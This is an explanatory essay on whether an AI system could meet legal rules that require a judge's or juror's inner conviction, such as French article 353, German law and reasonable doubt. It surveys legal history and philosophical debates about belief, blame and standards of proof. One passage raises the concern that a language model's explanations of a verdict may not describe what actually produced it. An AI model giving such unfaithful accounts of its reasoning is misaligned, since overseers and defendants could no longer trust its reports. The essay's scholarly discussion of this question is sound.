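# Can an AI hold the inner conviction that some legal decisions require?

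## Rules that require the decider to be convinced

In a French assize court, which tries the most serious crimes, the presiding judge reads the judges and jurors an instruction from article 353 of the Code of Criminal Procedure before they retire to decide on guilt. The instruction, which also hangs in large print in the deliberation room, ends with a single question, "Avez-vous une intime conviction ?", which translators render differently. French Business Law's *Article 353 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*, an online translation, has "Do you have a deep conviction?" The English version of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2011-113/115 QPC of 1 April 2011* (2011), a ruling by France's constitutional court, has "Are you fully convinced?" *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, by the legal scholar Engel (2008), has "Are you personally convinced?" The French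 phrase suggests all three senses. The closest plain translation is "inner conviction", meaning the personal certainty about the facts that French law, and similar rules elsewhere, require of a judge or juror.

Under these rules, a decision is legitimate only if the decider is convinced. For most of the rules' history only people judged cases, so nobody had to ask what kinds of things can be convinced. AI systems can now read a case file, weigh the evidence and state how sure they are. Whether such a system could meet a rule that demands conviction, or could only say it was convinced, depends a good deal on what the rules require. Those requirements are less clear than their solemn wording suggests.

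Article 353 does not require the judges and jurors to explain how they each became convinced, and it sets no rule for how much evidence is enough. They must instead question themselves "in silence and meditation" and look, "in the sincerity of their conscience", for the impression that the prosecution evidence and the defence have made on their reason. Because it is an impression that evidence has made on their reason, it differs from a gut feeling. Each of them then secretly writes yes or no on a slip that already bears the words "by my honour and conscience, I declare that", folds it and hands it to the president.

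The principle also applies outside the assize court. Under Article 427 of the same code, as the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 50093* summarises it, the criminal judge decides by inner conviction, but only on evidence that the parties have presented at the hearing and argued over in front of the judge. The French advocate Henri Leclerc wrote in *L'intime conviction du juge* that the whole French law of criminal proof rests on that article.

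### What the question replaced

Much of article 353 dates from 1791. For centuries before that, the courts of continental Europe had used fixed rules of proof. Della Torre (2025) traces the rise and collapse of these rules in *Taking the Evolution of the Standards of Proof for a Criminal Conviction*. Guilt had to be "clearer than the midday sun", and the rules specified what evidence met that standard. Two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a confession in court amounted to full proof. A single witness, or circumstantial evidence, generally made half proof at most, and half proof could not normally support a death sentence.

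Jurists built this system largely to keep judges from acting arbitrarily. But full proof was so hard to obtain that courts relied on confessions and used torture to get them. When circumstantial evidence was very strong, they also began imposing a lighter, "extraordinary" penalty. Judges still had plenty of discretion, because they decided whether a witness was credible. Historians have since corrected the Enlightenment picture of a judge forced to convict against his own belief whenever enough witnesses testified.

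Even so, once somebody has vetted the witnesses, a decider can apply a rule of that type without being convinced of anything, which matters for machines. The French revolutionaries replaced it with a requirement that the decider be convinced.

According to the *Commentaire aux Cahiers*, the Conseil constitutionnel's official commentary on its 2011 decision, Adrien Duport and his colleague Thouret persuaded the Constituent Assembly on 26 December 1790 that a jury's verdict should rest only on inner conviction formed by listening to oral argument. On 4 January 1791, Robespierre proposed a compromise that would keep the old rules of legal proof but stop a court from convicting on them if they went against what the judges themselves knew and believed. Duport replied that such a system would produce very bad judges instead of excellent jurors, and the Assembly sided with him. The decree of September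 1791 wrote inner conviction into the jurors' oath, and an instruction of the same month explained it to them. That instruction passed through the codes of 1795 and 1808 into the present article 353.

Della Torre points out that the phrase had two purposes in 1791. It freed jurors from the fixed rules, and it was also meant to set how sure they had to be. It serves the second purpose badly, because "intime" describes the conviction as inward without specifying how firm it must be. "Moral certainty", which meant much the same thing to French speakers of the time, at least contains the word "certainty". The nineteenth-century German jurist Mittermaier called the concept "imprecise and confusing", and some readers went on to treat it as a licence for intuition. The historian Massimo Nobili considers that reading anti-historical, since the 1791 text ties the conviction to the impression left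 by the evidence, and the wording supports him. The dominant interpretation in Europe today is that the conviction must be reasoned, so that the judge can explain it.

### Conviction with reasons attached

For more than two centuries, French juries convicted by answering "yes" to the questions put to them, without giving reasons. The European Court of Human Rights had accepted this where the questions were precise enough. In the case of Maurice Papon, the assize court had answered 768 questions, and the European Court held that their precision made up for the missing reasons. In 2009, however, it found a violation in Taxquet v. Belgium. A Belgian jury had answered "yes" to a single question covering several ways of taking part in a murder, so the convicted man could not tell which of them he was guilty of. The court's Grand Chamber confirmed the finding in 2010, but accepted that juries need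 not give reasons if other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict.

Two applicants brought the same complaint to the Conseil constitutionnel, which rejected it on 1 April 2011. It held that reasons protect against arbitrary judgment but that other guarantees can too, and it cited the oral hearing, the precise questions, the immediate deliberation and the majority required to convict. It even saw a merit in answers without reasons, because they ensured that the verdict "directly expresses the inner conviction of the members of the Assize Court".

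According to the official commentary, hardly anyone by then still argued that the nature of an assize court rules out giving reasons, since the lower criminal courts also judge by inner conviction and explain their decisions. Parliament changed the law within months, in August 2011. The instruction in article 353 now opens with the words "Subject to the requirement that reasons be given for the decision", but the rest still centers on the old question. Under article 365-1, the president or another judge of the court writes the reasons. For a guilty verdict, these set out the main evidence that "convinced the assize court", in French Business Law's translation.

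This arrangement is odd because one judge writes down what convinced a group whose members voted in secret and don't have to explain their votes. The statement draws on the group's discussion, but no one compares it with what convinced any particular juror. French law evidently tolerates a gap between a conviction and the explanation given for it.

The formula remains in force. Lefebvre Dalloz's *Supplément au Code de procédure pénale 2027* (2026) sets out the articles that a law of 23 July 2026 changed, and neither 353 nor 365-1 is among them. The same law extends the departmental criminal courts, where five professional judges sit without a jury, to repeat offenders who face fifteen or twenty years in prison. A rewritten code is due on 1 January 2029, but the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on its bills, has examined one that would allow a delay until September 2030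 at the latest.

### Germany and the International Criminal Court

German law is more explicit, in both civil and criminal cases. Section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the court to decide whether a factual claim is true "based on its personal conviction", considering the proceedings as a whole. Section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the court to decide according to its free conviction, drawn from the whole hearing.

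The leading case is the Anastasia judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, named after the Russian grand duchess the plaintiff claimed to be. According to Engel, the judgment says that a judge may not stop at assessing probabilities, and that even a very high probability is not enough. The judge may have doubts at first but must overcome them. Engel cites a German commentator who describes what the test requires as "the psychic state of taking a fact for true".

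These rules do not require absolute certainty. The Anastasia court accepted a degree of certainty that is enough for practical life, one that silences doubt without excluding it altogether. But a German judge who thinks a claim is 99 percent likely to be true and still does not quite believe it has to treat it as unproven.

Article 66(3) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires the Court to be convinced of the accused's guilt beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts. Della Torre reasonably counts article 66 among the signs that the Anglo-American formula of reasonable doubt has become a global standard, but the drafters also kept the verb "convinced" from the inner-conviction tradition.

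### Reasonable doubt as a state of mind

The history of "beyond reasonable doubt" suggests that it also requires the decider to be convinced, although common-law jurors are not asked about their inner conviction and the phrase can sound like a measurement of the evidence. Della Torre traces both "inner conviction" and "beyond reasonable doubt" to the "moral certainty" of medieval theologians, in particular Jean Gerson, who wanted to settle how sure a person had to be to act without sinning. Doubt became "reasonable" in later arguments about the same problem. In the first documented use of the phrase in an American court, at the Boston Massacre trial of 1770, Robert Treat Paine told the jurors to acquit if the evidence was not sufficient "to convince you beyond reasonable doubt".

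Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts gave the classic definition of reasonable doubt in Commonwealth v. Webster (1850). A reasonable doubt remains, he explained, when jurors "cannot say they feel an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty", that the charge is true. He also held that a probability is not enough, "though a strong one arising from the doctrine of chances". The German court made the same point 120 years later.

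In 1970, in In re Winship, the US Supreme Court made proof beyond reasonable doubt a constitutional requirement. Nine years later, in Jackson v. Virginia, it said that under this standard the fact-finder must reach a subjective state of near certainty. Under the same judgment, a reviewing court instead asks whether any rational fact-finder could have convicted on the evidence. English judges have mostly dropped the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" and tell jurors that they must be "sure", which is if anything more openly psychological.

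Pennsylvania's standard jury instructions tell jurors that they must be as convinced as they would be before acting without hesitation in an important matter of their own. The commentary to the instructions, which Engel quotes, compares proof beyond reasonable doubt to raising the temperature of a room to 75 degrees. It says that "no one may hold in their hand or find the 75th degree", yet a person in the room can sense when it is there. It adds that if courts ever developed a meter as precise as a thermometer, judges could tell jurors at what reading guilt is proven. The comparison implies that a juror is or is not convinced as a matter of fact, even though only the juror can tell, just as a room has a temperature whether or not anyone owns a thermometer.

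Some American definitions of reasonable doubt don't fit that picture. Courts have also explained it as a doubt for which one can give a reason, or as the absence of a high probability of guilt, and some jurisdictions forbid judges to define it at all. The word "reasonable" also makes the standard less psychological, since a doubt that a juror actually has may be silly. Some scholars argue from this that the standard should concern the evidence rather than the juror's state of mind. But a test that separates reasonable doubts from unreasonable ones still presupposes that someone has doubts.

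### The quarrel over whether the traditions differ

The American law professors Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin thought in 2002 that the two traditions were far apart on civil lawsuits, and that the continental one was mistaken. An American plaintiff normally wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, the "preponderance of the evidence". A French or German plaintiff has to convince the judge, in principle to the same standard as in a criminal trial. In passages that Engel quotes, Clermont and Sherwin wondered "how civilians can be so wrong" (civilians being lawyers in the civil-law tradition) and called the continental rules "downright bizarre". They attributed these rules to the upheaval of the French Revolution and a lack of interest in the problem afterwards. In *Standards of Proof in Japan and the United States*, Clermont suggested that such rules last because courts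 gain legitimacy from the "myth" that they "act only on true facts and not on mere probabilities".

Michele Taruffo, an Italian scholar of procedure, replied in 2003 that the two had collected scattered remarks, mainly by French authors, and taken them out of context without checking what continental courts do in practice. He accused them of relying on naive ideas of probability and truth. He also denied that intime conviction is the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

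Wright (2024), in *Proving Causation*, considers the supposed differences "greatly overstated" and rejects the common view that the civil standards require only a 50 percent probability. American lawyers speak of a standard of persuasion, and he argues that persuasion implies an element of conviction or belief that is missing when one has only a statistic about a class of cases.

In civil claims the gap looks real, at least in what judges tell juries. Pennsylvania's instruction has jurors imagine a balance scale and find for the plaintiff if it tips "even slightly". A juror could follow that instruction exactly without being convinced of anything. Engel, who defends the continental approach on psychological grounds, finds the conflict less pronounced in criminal trials, and the wording of Webster and of the Pennsylvania instructions supports him. Clermont's remark about myth also deserves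 to be taken seriously. If the demand for conviction exists to make verdicts acceptable to the public, then a machine's conviction would have to be one that the public could believe in, which is a separate requirement from accuracy.

### Belief, credence and acceptance

Part of the trouble in that quarrel is that "being convinced" can refer to several attitudes, which philosophers name separately. After hearing the witnesses, a juror might put the chance that a man on trial set fire to a shop at 0.95. That number is her credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Belief is taking something to be true. If she believes that he set the fire, she no longer treats his innocence as an open possibility.

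High credence and belief usually go together, but not always. Suppose the only evidence were that a hundred people broke into the shop, that ninety-five of them helped to start the fire, and that he was one of the hundred. Her credence that he helped could still be 0.95, yet she might well not believe that he in particular did. Wright has this case in mind when he complains about bare statistics, and Shaw seems to mean something similar by the "doctrine of chances".

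To accept something is to decide to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Suppose the juror learns that the man confessed, and the judge then excludes the confession because the police got it by beating him. She may still believe that he did it, but she must reach her verdict as if there had been no confession. If the remaining evidence is weak, she must vote to acquit, accepting his innocence for the purposes of the trial.

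Under both Anastasia and Webster, a high credence is not enough. Acceptance is harder to rule out, because a verdict is itself a kind of acceptance, in which the court settles on treating guilt as a fact and sentences accordingly. Still, a juror who decided for respectable reasons to treat the accused as guilty, without believing it, could not honestly answer yes to the question in article 353. The article's plain wording requires something like a firm belief.

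### The state, the route to it and the report

The rules combine three demands. The decider must be in a certain state, must have reached it in a proper way, and must report it sincerely. The closing question of article 353 concerns the state. The silent self-examination concerns how the decider reaches that state, as does the rule in article 427 that confines the judge to evidence argued over in court. The ballot slip, with its "honour and conscience", concerns sincerity, as the oath did in 1791.

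In ordinary cases, one of these can be present without another. A juror who makes up her mind from a newspaper on the first morning has the conviction but formed it improperly. Another juror follows every argument carefully and stays unconvinced, but writes "yes" because the others want to go home, so his report is false despite his faultless conduct during the hearing. Someone could also go through all the right steps and sincerely report a conviction he does not have, because he is mistaken about his own state of mind.

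Courts enforce these demands unevenly. They can do a lot to control how a decider becomes convinced, by excluding evidence, insisting on precise questions, ordering a retrial or, since 2011, reading the written reasons. They can do little to ensure sincerity beyond the oath and the solemn wording. They have no test for whether the decider is actually convinced, and have never much needed one, because jurors are human and everyone assumes that humans can be convinced.

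Nobody is entitled to make that assumption about a language model. A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it and repeats. Given a case file, it will produce a verdict, and if a user asks how sure it is, it will answer "95 percent" or "I am convinced". But it produces those words by the same procedure as all its others, and it learned from text full of people declaring how sure they are. The statement may report something inside the model that represents its confidence and affects what it does, or it may equally be just what a confident person would have written at that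 point. Nobody can settle this question for a juror by looking inside, but researchers with access to a model can record every number it computes on the way to its answer. That is closer to the Pennsylvania commentary's imaginary meter than anything a courtroom has had, provided someone can work out which numbers to read and what they mean.

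## The view that only a person can hold the required conviction

Many lawyers and philosophers would doubt that such a meter could ever detect conviction in a machine. They think that only a person can be convinced in the way these rules require, and that a program that prints "I am convinced" is at best imitating a convinced person. Their reasons differ, and a reply to one often doesn't address the others.

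### Blame and bare probability

Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert and only 10 paid. The organisers gave out no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The prosecutor picks one man from the crowd and charges him with getting in without paying. The probability that he did so is 99 percent, since 990 of the 1,000 did, but few people would convict him on that probability alone.

Philosophers call this the gatecrasher case, and it is puzzling because 99 percent is well above the usual figures for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, discusses a threshold based on the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful acquittal does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful conviction does 10, and p is the probability of guilt, then the expected harm is 10(1 − p) for convicting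 and p for acquitting. Convicting therefore does less expected harm once p exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. Ross puts the threshold at 90 percent and adds that some surveys of judges give roughly the same figure. The expected harm is 0.1 for convicting the man at the concert and 0.99 for acquitting him, and the figures are the same for everyone else in the crowd, including the ten who paid.

One explanation of the reluctance to convict is that a verdict is a kind of blame, and blame needs belief. Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) that a rational person's beliefs cannot be calculated from her credences. A woman who suspects a colleague of taking her phone either blames him or doesn't. A credence of 0.6 that he took it doesn't make her blame him at 60 percent strength. If she believes he took it, how much she blames him depends on how bad the theft was. Buchak concludes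 that if people are right to hold each other responsible in this way, even an ideally rational person needs beliefs, because blame cannot be based on credences alone.

Enoch and Spectre make a similar point about resentment in *Statistical resentment*. If an employee learns that 95 percent of his co-workers badmouth each other, it would be inappropriate for him to resent any particular one of them on that basis. His resentment could be appropriate if a reliable friend told him that a particular co-worker had done it, even though friends are sometimes wrong too.

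If blaming someone requires believing they are guilty, and a machine has only probabilities, then a machine cannot properly find anyone guilty, even if the probability of guilt is 99.9 percent. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to apply rules for individual believers to courts at all. Ross tries to answer this objection in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*.

*Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistical evidence should be enough on its own for a criminal conviction. Enoch himself, in a 2012 article with Spectre and Talia Fisher, asked why courts should ever give up accuracy, and so make more mistakes, to give their verdicts some further philosophical merit. Summers (2023) quotes the article in *The Epistemic Ambitions of the Criminal Trial*. But convicting on statistical evidence alone would mean changing the rules, because Webster and Anastasia both hold that a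 strong probability is not enough.

A better reply accepts that nobody should convict the man at the concert but denies that the case counts against machines, because the problem lies in the evidence. A human judge with only the attendance figures couldn't properly convict him either. If a credible eyewitness testified to seeing him on the fence, a machine would have the same sort of evidence that a human would need.

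This holds even though a machine calculates with probabilities. A language model's probabilities attach to pieces of text, so the probability that the next word will be "guilty" is not the probability that the accused did it. Whether those calculations give rise to anything like a belief about the accused is a separate question, which remains open for philosophers who define belief by its function. The claim that a machine has only probabilities therefore needs its own argument, which the gatecrasher case doesn't provide.

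### Ordinary belief and legal belief

The obvious argument is that belief is a state of mind and machines have no minds. Summers, a law professor in Zurich, also calls belief a psychological state that aims at truth. In *Could Robot Judges Believe?*, a comment on Summers's article, Gless (2023) applies the idea to a real machine.

In a case that Swiss news media reported in 2016, a driver ran over a woman on a motor scooter and injured her badly after ignoring repeated warnings from the car's drowsiness detector. Such detectors measure steering movements, body tension, breathing and eyelid movements, among other things. They issue a warning when the signs of fatigue pass a threshold, which might be as low as 80 percent certainty. Nobody could recreate the minutes before the crash, so the recorded warnings were the only available proof that the driver was unfit to drive. According to Gless,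 the judge had to either believe the detector's assessment or discard the proof.

Gless sees little harm in saying that the detector believed the driver was tired, in the everyday sense of "believed". People already say that their phone "believes" another route is better, and she suspects the dispute may be only semantic. The detector also does something like judgment, because it must tell a sleepy driver from one who is swerving around toads or squinting because of an eye disease. If belief has to be psychological, a robot cannot have beliefs, because it has no psyche. But Gless wonders whether people who insist on this want a human mind or only the faculties needed to assess evidence adequately.

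Legal belief is a narrower notion, which she takes from Summers. A judge legally believes something if she trusts the result of a process that followed all the relevant procedural rules. Summers says that the fact-finder must believe "in the right way" and that a judge's personal belief is not enough. In Summers (2024), *Reply to the Comments on Epistemic Ambitions of the Criminal Trial*, she considers a court that uses tainted evidence to convict a man who happens to be guilty. The court's belief is true only by luck, and Summers thinks the conviction is incompatible with his right to a defence.

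Summers also defends belief against the legal philosopher Ferrer Beltrán, who holds that judges merely accept facts as proven. Ferrer Beltrán points out that a judge who is privately convinced of guilt must sometimes acquit because the evidence at trial falls short. Summers answers that a criminal court has to settle only whether it believes the accused is guilty. A judge who acquits therefore doesn't have to believe, or pretend to believe, that the accused is innocent.

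Gless points out that robots at first seem better placed in law than in ordinary life, because the law defines belief by procedure and programmers can make robots follow every rule without deviation. She also concedes that a robot calibrated for objectivity could give the evaluation of evidence a far stronger rational foundation than one individual's belief, if the law accepted mathematical probability as a decisive reason. She even plays down the worry that having a robot assess a person's alleged crime offends that person's dignity, and thinks this may be more a problem of assigning tasks badly than a fundamental objection.

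### Reasons owed to the accused

Gless nonetheless decides against robot belief, concluding that robots cannot assist criminal proof until they can explain themselves. Taken literally, that is too strong, since she lists digital breathalysers and DNA analysis systems among the robots that already help with fact-finding. The requirement is more plausible if it applies to whoever, or whatever, reaches the verdict.

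The condition rests on a view of what a trial is for. The philosopher Antony Duff, whose work both women discuss, sees a trial as a way of calling a person to answer a charge of public wrongdoing. For Duff, a conviction is justified partly because the accused had a fair chance to answer and gave no answer that cleared him. Summers is wary of this view, because criminal trials are too tightly controlled to be a free exchange between the state and the accused. She prefers to speak of a right to a defence, under which a court may convict someone only after he has been able to respond to the prosecution's case.

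On either account, a court addresses its verdict to a person and owes him reasons he can understand. The European Court of Human Rights requires that the public be able to understand the verdict too. Gless writes that it would certainly violate human dignity if a machine judged someone and nobody gave reasons. She sees the same concern behind the rejection of lie detectors.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a difficulty for appeals to dignity when he asked what further wrong the accused suffers by not getting a hearing if the verdict is accurate. Summers answers that people can legitimately expect treatment that meets the legal standards, whatever the outcome. On her view, having a human decide is far from sufficient, because human institutions must meet those standards too. Swiss prosecutors can impose up to six months in prison through proceedings that involve no automatic supervision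 by a judge and substantially restrict the right to be heard. These proceedings account for almost 90 percent of the country's criminal judgments, and Summers thinks this calls the legitimacy of the whole system of punishment into question.

Her account doesn't obviously require a person either, since a machine could in principle hear the accused's arguments and respond to them. Summers does endorse Gless's conclusion and calls truth-finding at trial a human exercise, but the obstacle they both name is the lack of an explanation.

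That obstacle has changed since Gless wrote. A drowsiness detector can't produce an explanation for its warnings, but language models can on request. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes three AI jurors who all voted to acquit a teenager. They explained that there was too little evidence, beyond his physical presence, that he shared the criminal intent. Their reasons are intelligible, and a defendant could dispute them.

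Gless could fairly reply that she asked for more than a fluent paragraph, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. She wants robots to give reasons for their beliefs. Brought up to date, her objection is that nobody should assume a model's explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the decision. This objection is serious, but researchers can investigate it, and it no longer depends on what kind of thing a machine is.

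It is also a stricter demand than the law makes of people. French assize courts now give written reasons, but no juror has to explain his or her own vote.

### Correlations in place of reasons

Even a faithful explanation might be useless to the accused if it described only a mass of correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi bases his case against AI judges on this point in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).

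Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to assume that a machine fully understands the meaning of its own judgments, and his argument allows that it might be conscious. His title may lead readers to expect the more familiar complaint that machines handle symbols without understanding them, which the philosopher John Searle illustrated with his Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and passes out good answers in Chinese. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the Chinese Room completely irrelevant to his argument.

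Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two judges. One is a Martian who knows physics well enough to predict, from the arrangement of particles, the exact ink marks a human judge would have left on the page. The other is a "syntax monster" that predicts the same text from patterns of characters in earlier documents. Each issues, word for word, the judgment the human would have written, which orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, an honest Martian could only talk about particles, and an honest monster only about which characters tend to appear together. Neither would tell Tom anything about whether he ought to pay. The written judgment contains legal reasons, but the decision wasn't based on them, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could walk away with a chuckle.

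He argues that every data-driven AI system is in the monster's position, because such systems work by correlation, and better data makes them more accurate without changing that. For the same reason, he rejects the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's proposal to evaluate AI judges by how persuasive their writing is.

The thought experiment stipulates how the monster decides, but researchers have to find out how a real model does. Developers train a language model to predict text, but that alone doesn't reveal what the model computes to make its predictions. Keeping track of whether a debtor has already paid may help it predict how a sound argument about the debt will end. If a model does keep track of this, and its answer depends on it, the comparison with the monster starts to look unfair. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that this is still correlation. Yet he also says that his argument is compatible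 with defining mental states by their function, because he thinks that human judges and AI judges function differently. That claim is empirical, so evidence about how the systems work could count against it.

His argument may not apply to inner conviction. Juries give no reasons, and he admits that this is a powerful objection. He sketches a possible reply, that only questions of law need the kind of rationale Tom asked for, while correlations are a proper basis for settling facts. An AI juror's vote would then have everything it needs, which he says "may not be a terrible outcome". He isn't sure that this reply works, and as a fallback he offers to limit his case to trials without juries. Inner conviction is certainty about the facts, so the distinction that might excuse human jurors from giving a rationale would excuse a machine too.

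### The abilities that judging takes

Judging also requires skills. A trial judge has to follow up a witness's unexpected answer, notice when a story doesn't fit the way people behave, and decide how far to trust a document or an expert. The judge then has to apply rules that leave room for discretion and give reasons that come from the process of deciding. One could argue that these skills depend on having lived among people, so machines will never have them, and that producing text that reads like a judgment doesn't show that a machine has them.

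Any list of skills that current systems lack will quickly go out of date. Ebrahimi Afrouzi avoids relying on such gaps because, with enough progress, the work of machines may become indistinguishable from that of human judges. The argument from lived experience is less likely to go out of date, but anyone who makes it must explain what the experience contributes if it makes no difference to the work.

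Verdicts alone can't show whether AI jurors have the necessary skills. In the real case behind the North Carolina mock trial, the judge convicted quickly and the state's court of appeals affirmed. UNC School of Law raises the possibility that the AI jurors' careful analysis exposed human bias, but also that they missed something essential about justice.

Conviction doesn't require skill. A judge who is bad at reading witnesses can still be fully convinced by a liar. Poor skills would be a good reason to keep a machine off the bench, but they wouldn't show that it cannot be convinced.

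### The moral weight of judging

Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judgment. Jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place and think about what their verdict will do to others. They also have to attend to the quality of their doubt, whereas an AI tool measures only its quantity. One doubt may mean that the jurors should talk more, and another that the evidence isn't good enough. Chakravarti shows what a score leaves out with the film "Mercy", released in January 2026, in which a police officer accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 percent before a court run by an AI judge executes him.

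She draws on the legal scholar James Q. Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to the fears of medieval Christian jurors. They believed that judgment and punishment belonged to God, and they were afraid to take them on. By the 1700s courts had adopted the phrase to acknowledge that hesitation. Whitman suggests that the unanimity rule could also give jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people shared the responsibility. This fits the theological origin of "moral certainty", a phrase that Ross describes as tying proof to the conscience of the person looking at the evidence.

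If this history is a guide to what the rules mean, being convinced includes being prepared to answer for the judgment, as well as believing the accused is guilty. A machine with nothing to fear from being wrong could not be convinced in that sense, however good its estimates were.

But if the formula began as relief for frightened consciences, the history can also be read as the law trying to manage fear, with the burden shared among twelve people to lighten it. A decision-maker with no soul at risk would not need that relief. The law also does not require anguish. A juror who calmly votes guilty on overwhelming evidence has broken no rule, and article 353 directs her to consider the impression the evidence made on her reason. As for the quality of doubt, the AI jurors in North Carolina gave more than a percentage. They named the element of the crime that they found the prosecution had failed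 to prove.

These replies are stronger against the claim about feeling than against the claim about responsibility. On the assize ballot, each juror declares a verdict "by my honour and conscience", which presupposes someone whose honour would suffer if the declaration were false. A language model can print the same words but would lose nothing if they were false. If the rules require someone with something to lose, a person will have to fill that role for now, though perhaps not the same person who weighs the evidence.

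## The view that conviction is not what makes a verdict legitimate

The Spanish legal philosopher Jordi Ferrer Beltrán denies that conviction helps to make a verdict legitimate. In his 2021 book *Prueba sin convicción* ("Proof without conviction"), he argues that a court should ask how well the evidence supports the charge, and that whether the judge believes the charge has no bearing on the answer. If he is right, a machine's lack of conviction is not a reason to reject it, though it may fail for other reasons.

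### Why conviction fails as a test

Ferrer Beltrán (2020), in *Sobre el deber de motivación de las decisiones probatorias*, describes a "persuasive conception" of proof, in which declaring a fact proven means that the judge or juror has become convinced of it. He thinks rules of inner conviction commit courts to this view. On this view, a judge or juror who sincerely reports her conviction cannot be mistaken about whether the fact was proven, and two judges can hear the same evidence and decide opposite ways without either being wrong. An appeal on the facts then makes little sense, because the higher court has no error to correct.

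In 1983, Spain's Constitutional Court accepted that two courts could legitimately reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. A judge had acquitted a man accused of small-scale drug dealing because the evidence did not convince him, and an appeal court then convicted the man on the same evidence. The Constitutional Court called the first judge's reasoning impeccable. It also found that the guilty verdict did not violate the presumption of innocence, since both courts were equally free to weigh the evidence according to conscience. Ferrer Beltrán replies that if the same evidence makes it equally impeccable to convict and to acquit, choosing either is a textbook case of arbitrariness.

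He thinks a duty to give reasons makes no sense under such a rule either. People don't choose their beliefs, and he holds that only voluntary acts can be justified or unjustified. A judge could try to explain what caused her belief, but the causes include her past, her prejudices and much else that she cannot see. She can justify the content of the belief by pointing to the evidence, but that justification is equally good or bad whoever holds the belief, and even if nobody does.

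*La regla del estándar de prueba como engranaje de los sistemas procesales*, Carbonell Bellolio's (2021) review of the book, sets out the rest of the argument. A legal system that appeals to the judge's convictions has no rule for when the evidence is sufficient. Without such a rule, judges cannot justify their findings of fact, and without justified findings the guarantee of due process is an illusion.

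The American philosopher Larry Laudan made a similar complaint about reasonable doubt. Coloma Correa, Lira Rodríguez and Sandoval Ayala (2025) quote him in *Dudas razonables* calling the criminal trial "a parody of a system of proof". In medicine or the natural sciences, investigators use a standard of proof to determine when their evidence entitles them to treat something as proven. Jurors who hear that they need an "abiding conviction" learn nothing about what strong evidence of guilt looks like. Laudan thought such instructions confuse how strongly someone holds a belief with whether the belief is justified.

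Aguilera (2020), in *Some implications of an epistemic-intersubjective interpretation*, imagines a juror who realizes on honest reflection that she is sure of the accused's guilt mainly because he strikes her as a very bad person, perhaps because of his social group. Under a rule that requires only inner conviction, she must still convict him.

Few real rules require only conviction. Under article 353, jurors must consider the impression that the evidence has made on their reason, so Aguilera's juror would be breaking it, and article 427 limits what evidence a judge may use. But neither article specifies how much evidence is enough, and the criticism holds on that point. The argument establishes that conviction is not sufficient for a legitimate verdict. A defender of article 353 could agree and still think conviction is necessary. On that view, a court may find the accused guilty only if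 the evidence meets some standard and the court's members also believe the accused did it. Ferrer Beltrán considers mixtures of the two approaches incoherent, but this one seems coherent. To reject it, he needs a reason why belief adds nothing once the evidence is sufficient.

### An objective standard applied to a burglary

Instead of conviction, Ferrer Beltrán sets requirements for the evidence. His earlier short paper, *Los estándares de prueba en el proceso penal español*, gives two conditions for treating guilt as proven. First, the hypothesis of guilt must have survived serious testing by explaining the available data and predicting new data that were then confirmed. Second, the prosecution must have refuted every other plausible hypothesis that explains the same data and is compatible with innocence.

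In *Is it possible to formulate a precise, objective standard of proof?*, González Lagier gives an example of how this would work. Shortly after a burglary, police arrest a man near the house and find the stolen goods and a metal lever on him. His guilt would explain both. If he is guilty, the lever should also match the marks on the door. Suppose an examiner finds that it does. The man says he found the goods and the lever in an alley, which is plausible and explains the match just as well. If a neighbour's camera recorded a single burglar whose face is clearly his, the footage refutes his story and the court should convict. If nothing contradicts his story, the court must acquit, even if all its members are certain that he is lying.

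The Spanish legal theorist Juan Carlos Bayón objected that scientists can run another test when they are unsure, whereas a court has to decide on the evidence it already has. Aguilera answers that the court only has to check the predictions against that evidence and count any important gap against the prosecution, such as a failure to compare the lever with the door.

The standard also gives the right result for the man at the concert, since nothing rules out his being one of the ten people who paid. It does so without any claim about blame or belief, which weakens the argument that belief must be what is missing.

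According to Carbonell Bellolio, the 2021 book offers seven standards of differing strictness, because a court needs less evidence to order a provisional measure than to convict. All of them rely on inductive probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a hypothesis, rather than on a numerical threshold. A machine that gave a 97 percent chance of guilt would therefore not have met any of them, even if the number were accurate. Setting the strictness of each standard is a political choice about which errors are worse. Ferrer Beltrán says his standard for conviction expresses his views on criminal policy.

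### Accepting what one does not believe

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen reached a related conclusion from the nature of belief. In a 1991 paper, he argued that a jury should say what it accepts rather than what it believes. In a later book, quoted by González Lagier, he describes accepting something as adopting "a policy of judging, suggesting or postulating" it. Belief is involuntary, whereas acceptance is a decision, so people can be responsible for what they accept in a way that they can't be for what they believe.

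A juror who has heard about an excluded confession can't choose to stop believing that the defendant is guilty, but she can choose what to base her vote on. If jurors had to report their beliefs, she would have to either lie or convict on evidence the law forbids her to use.

Presumptions are a stronger example. In González Lagier's example, a father and son die in the same car accident and nobody can tell who died first. Spanish law presumes that they died at the same moment. A judge has to accept this to settle the inheritance, although she has no reason to believe it and may think it very unlikely.

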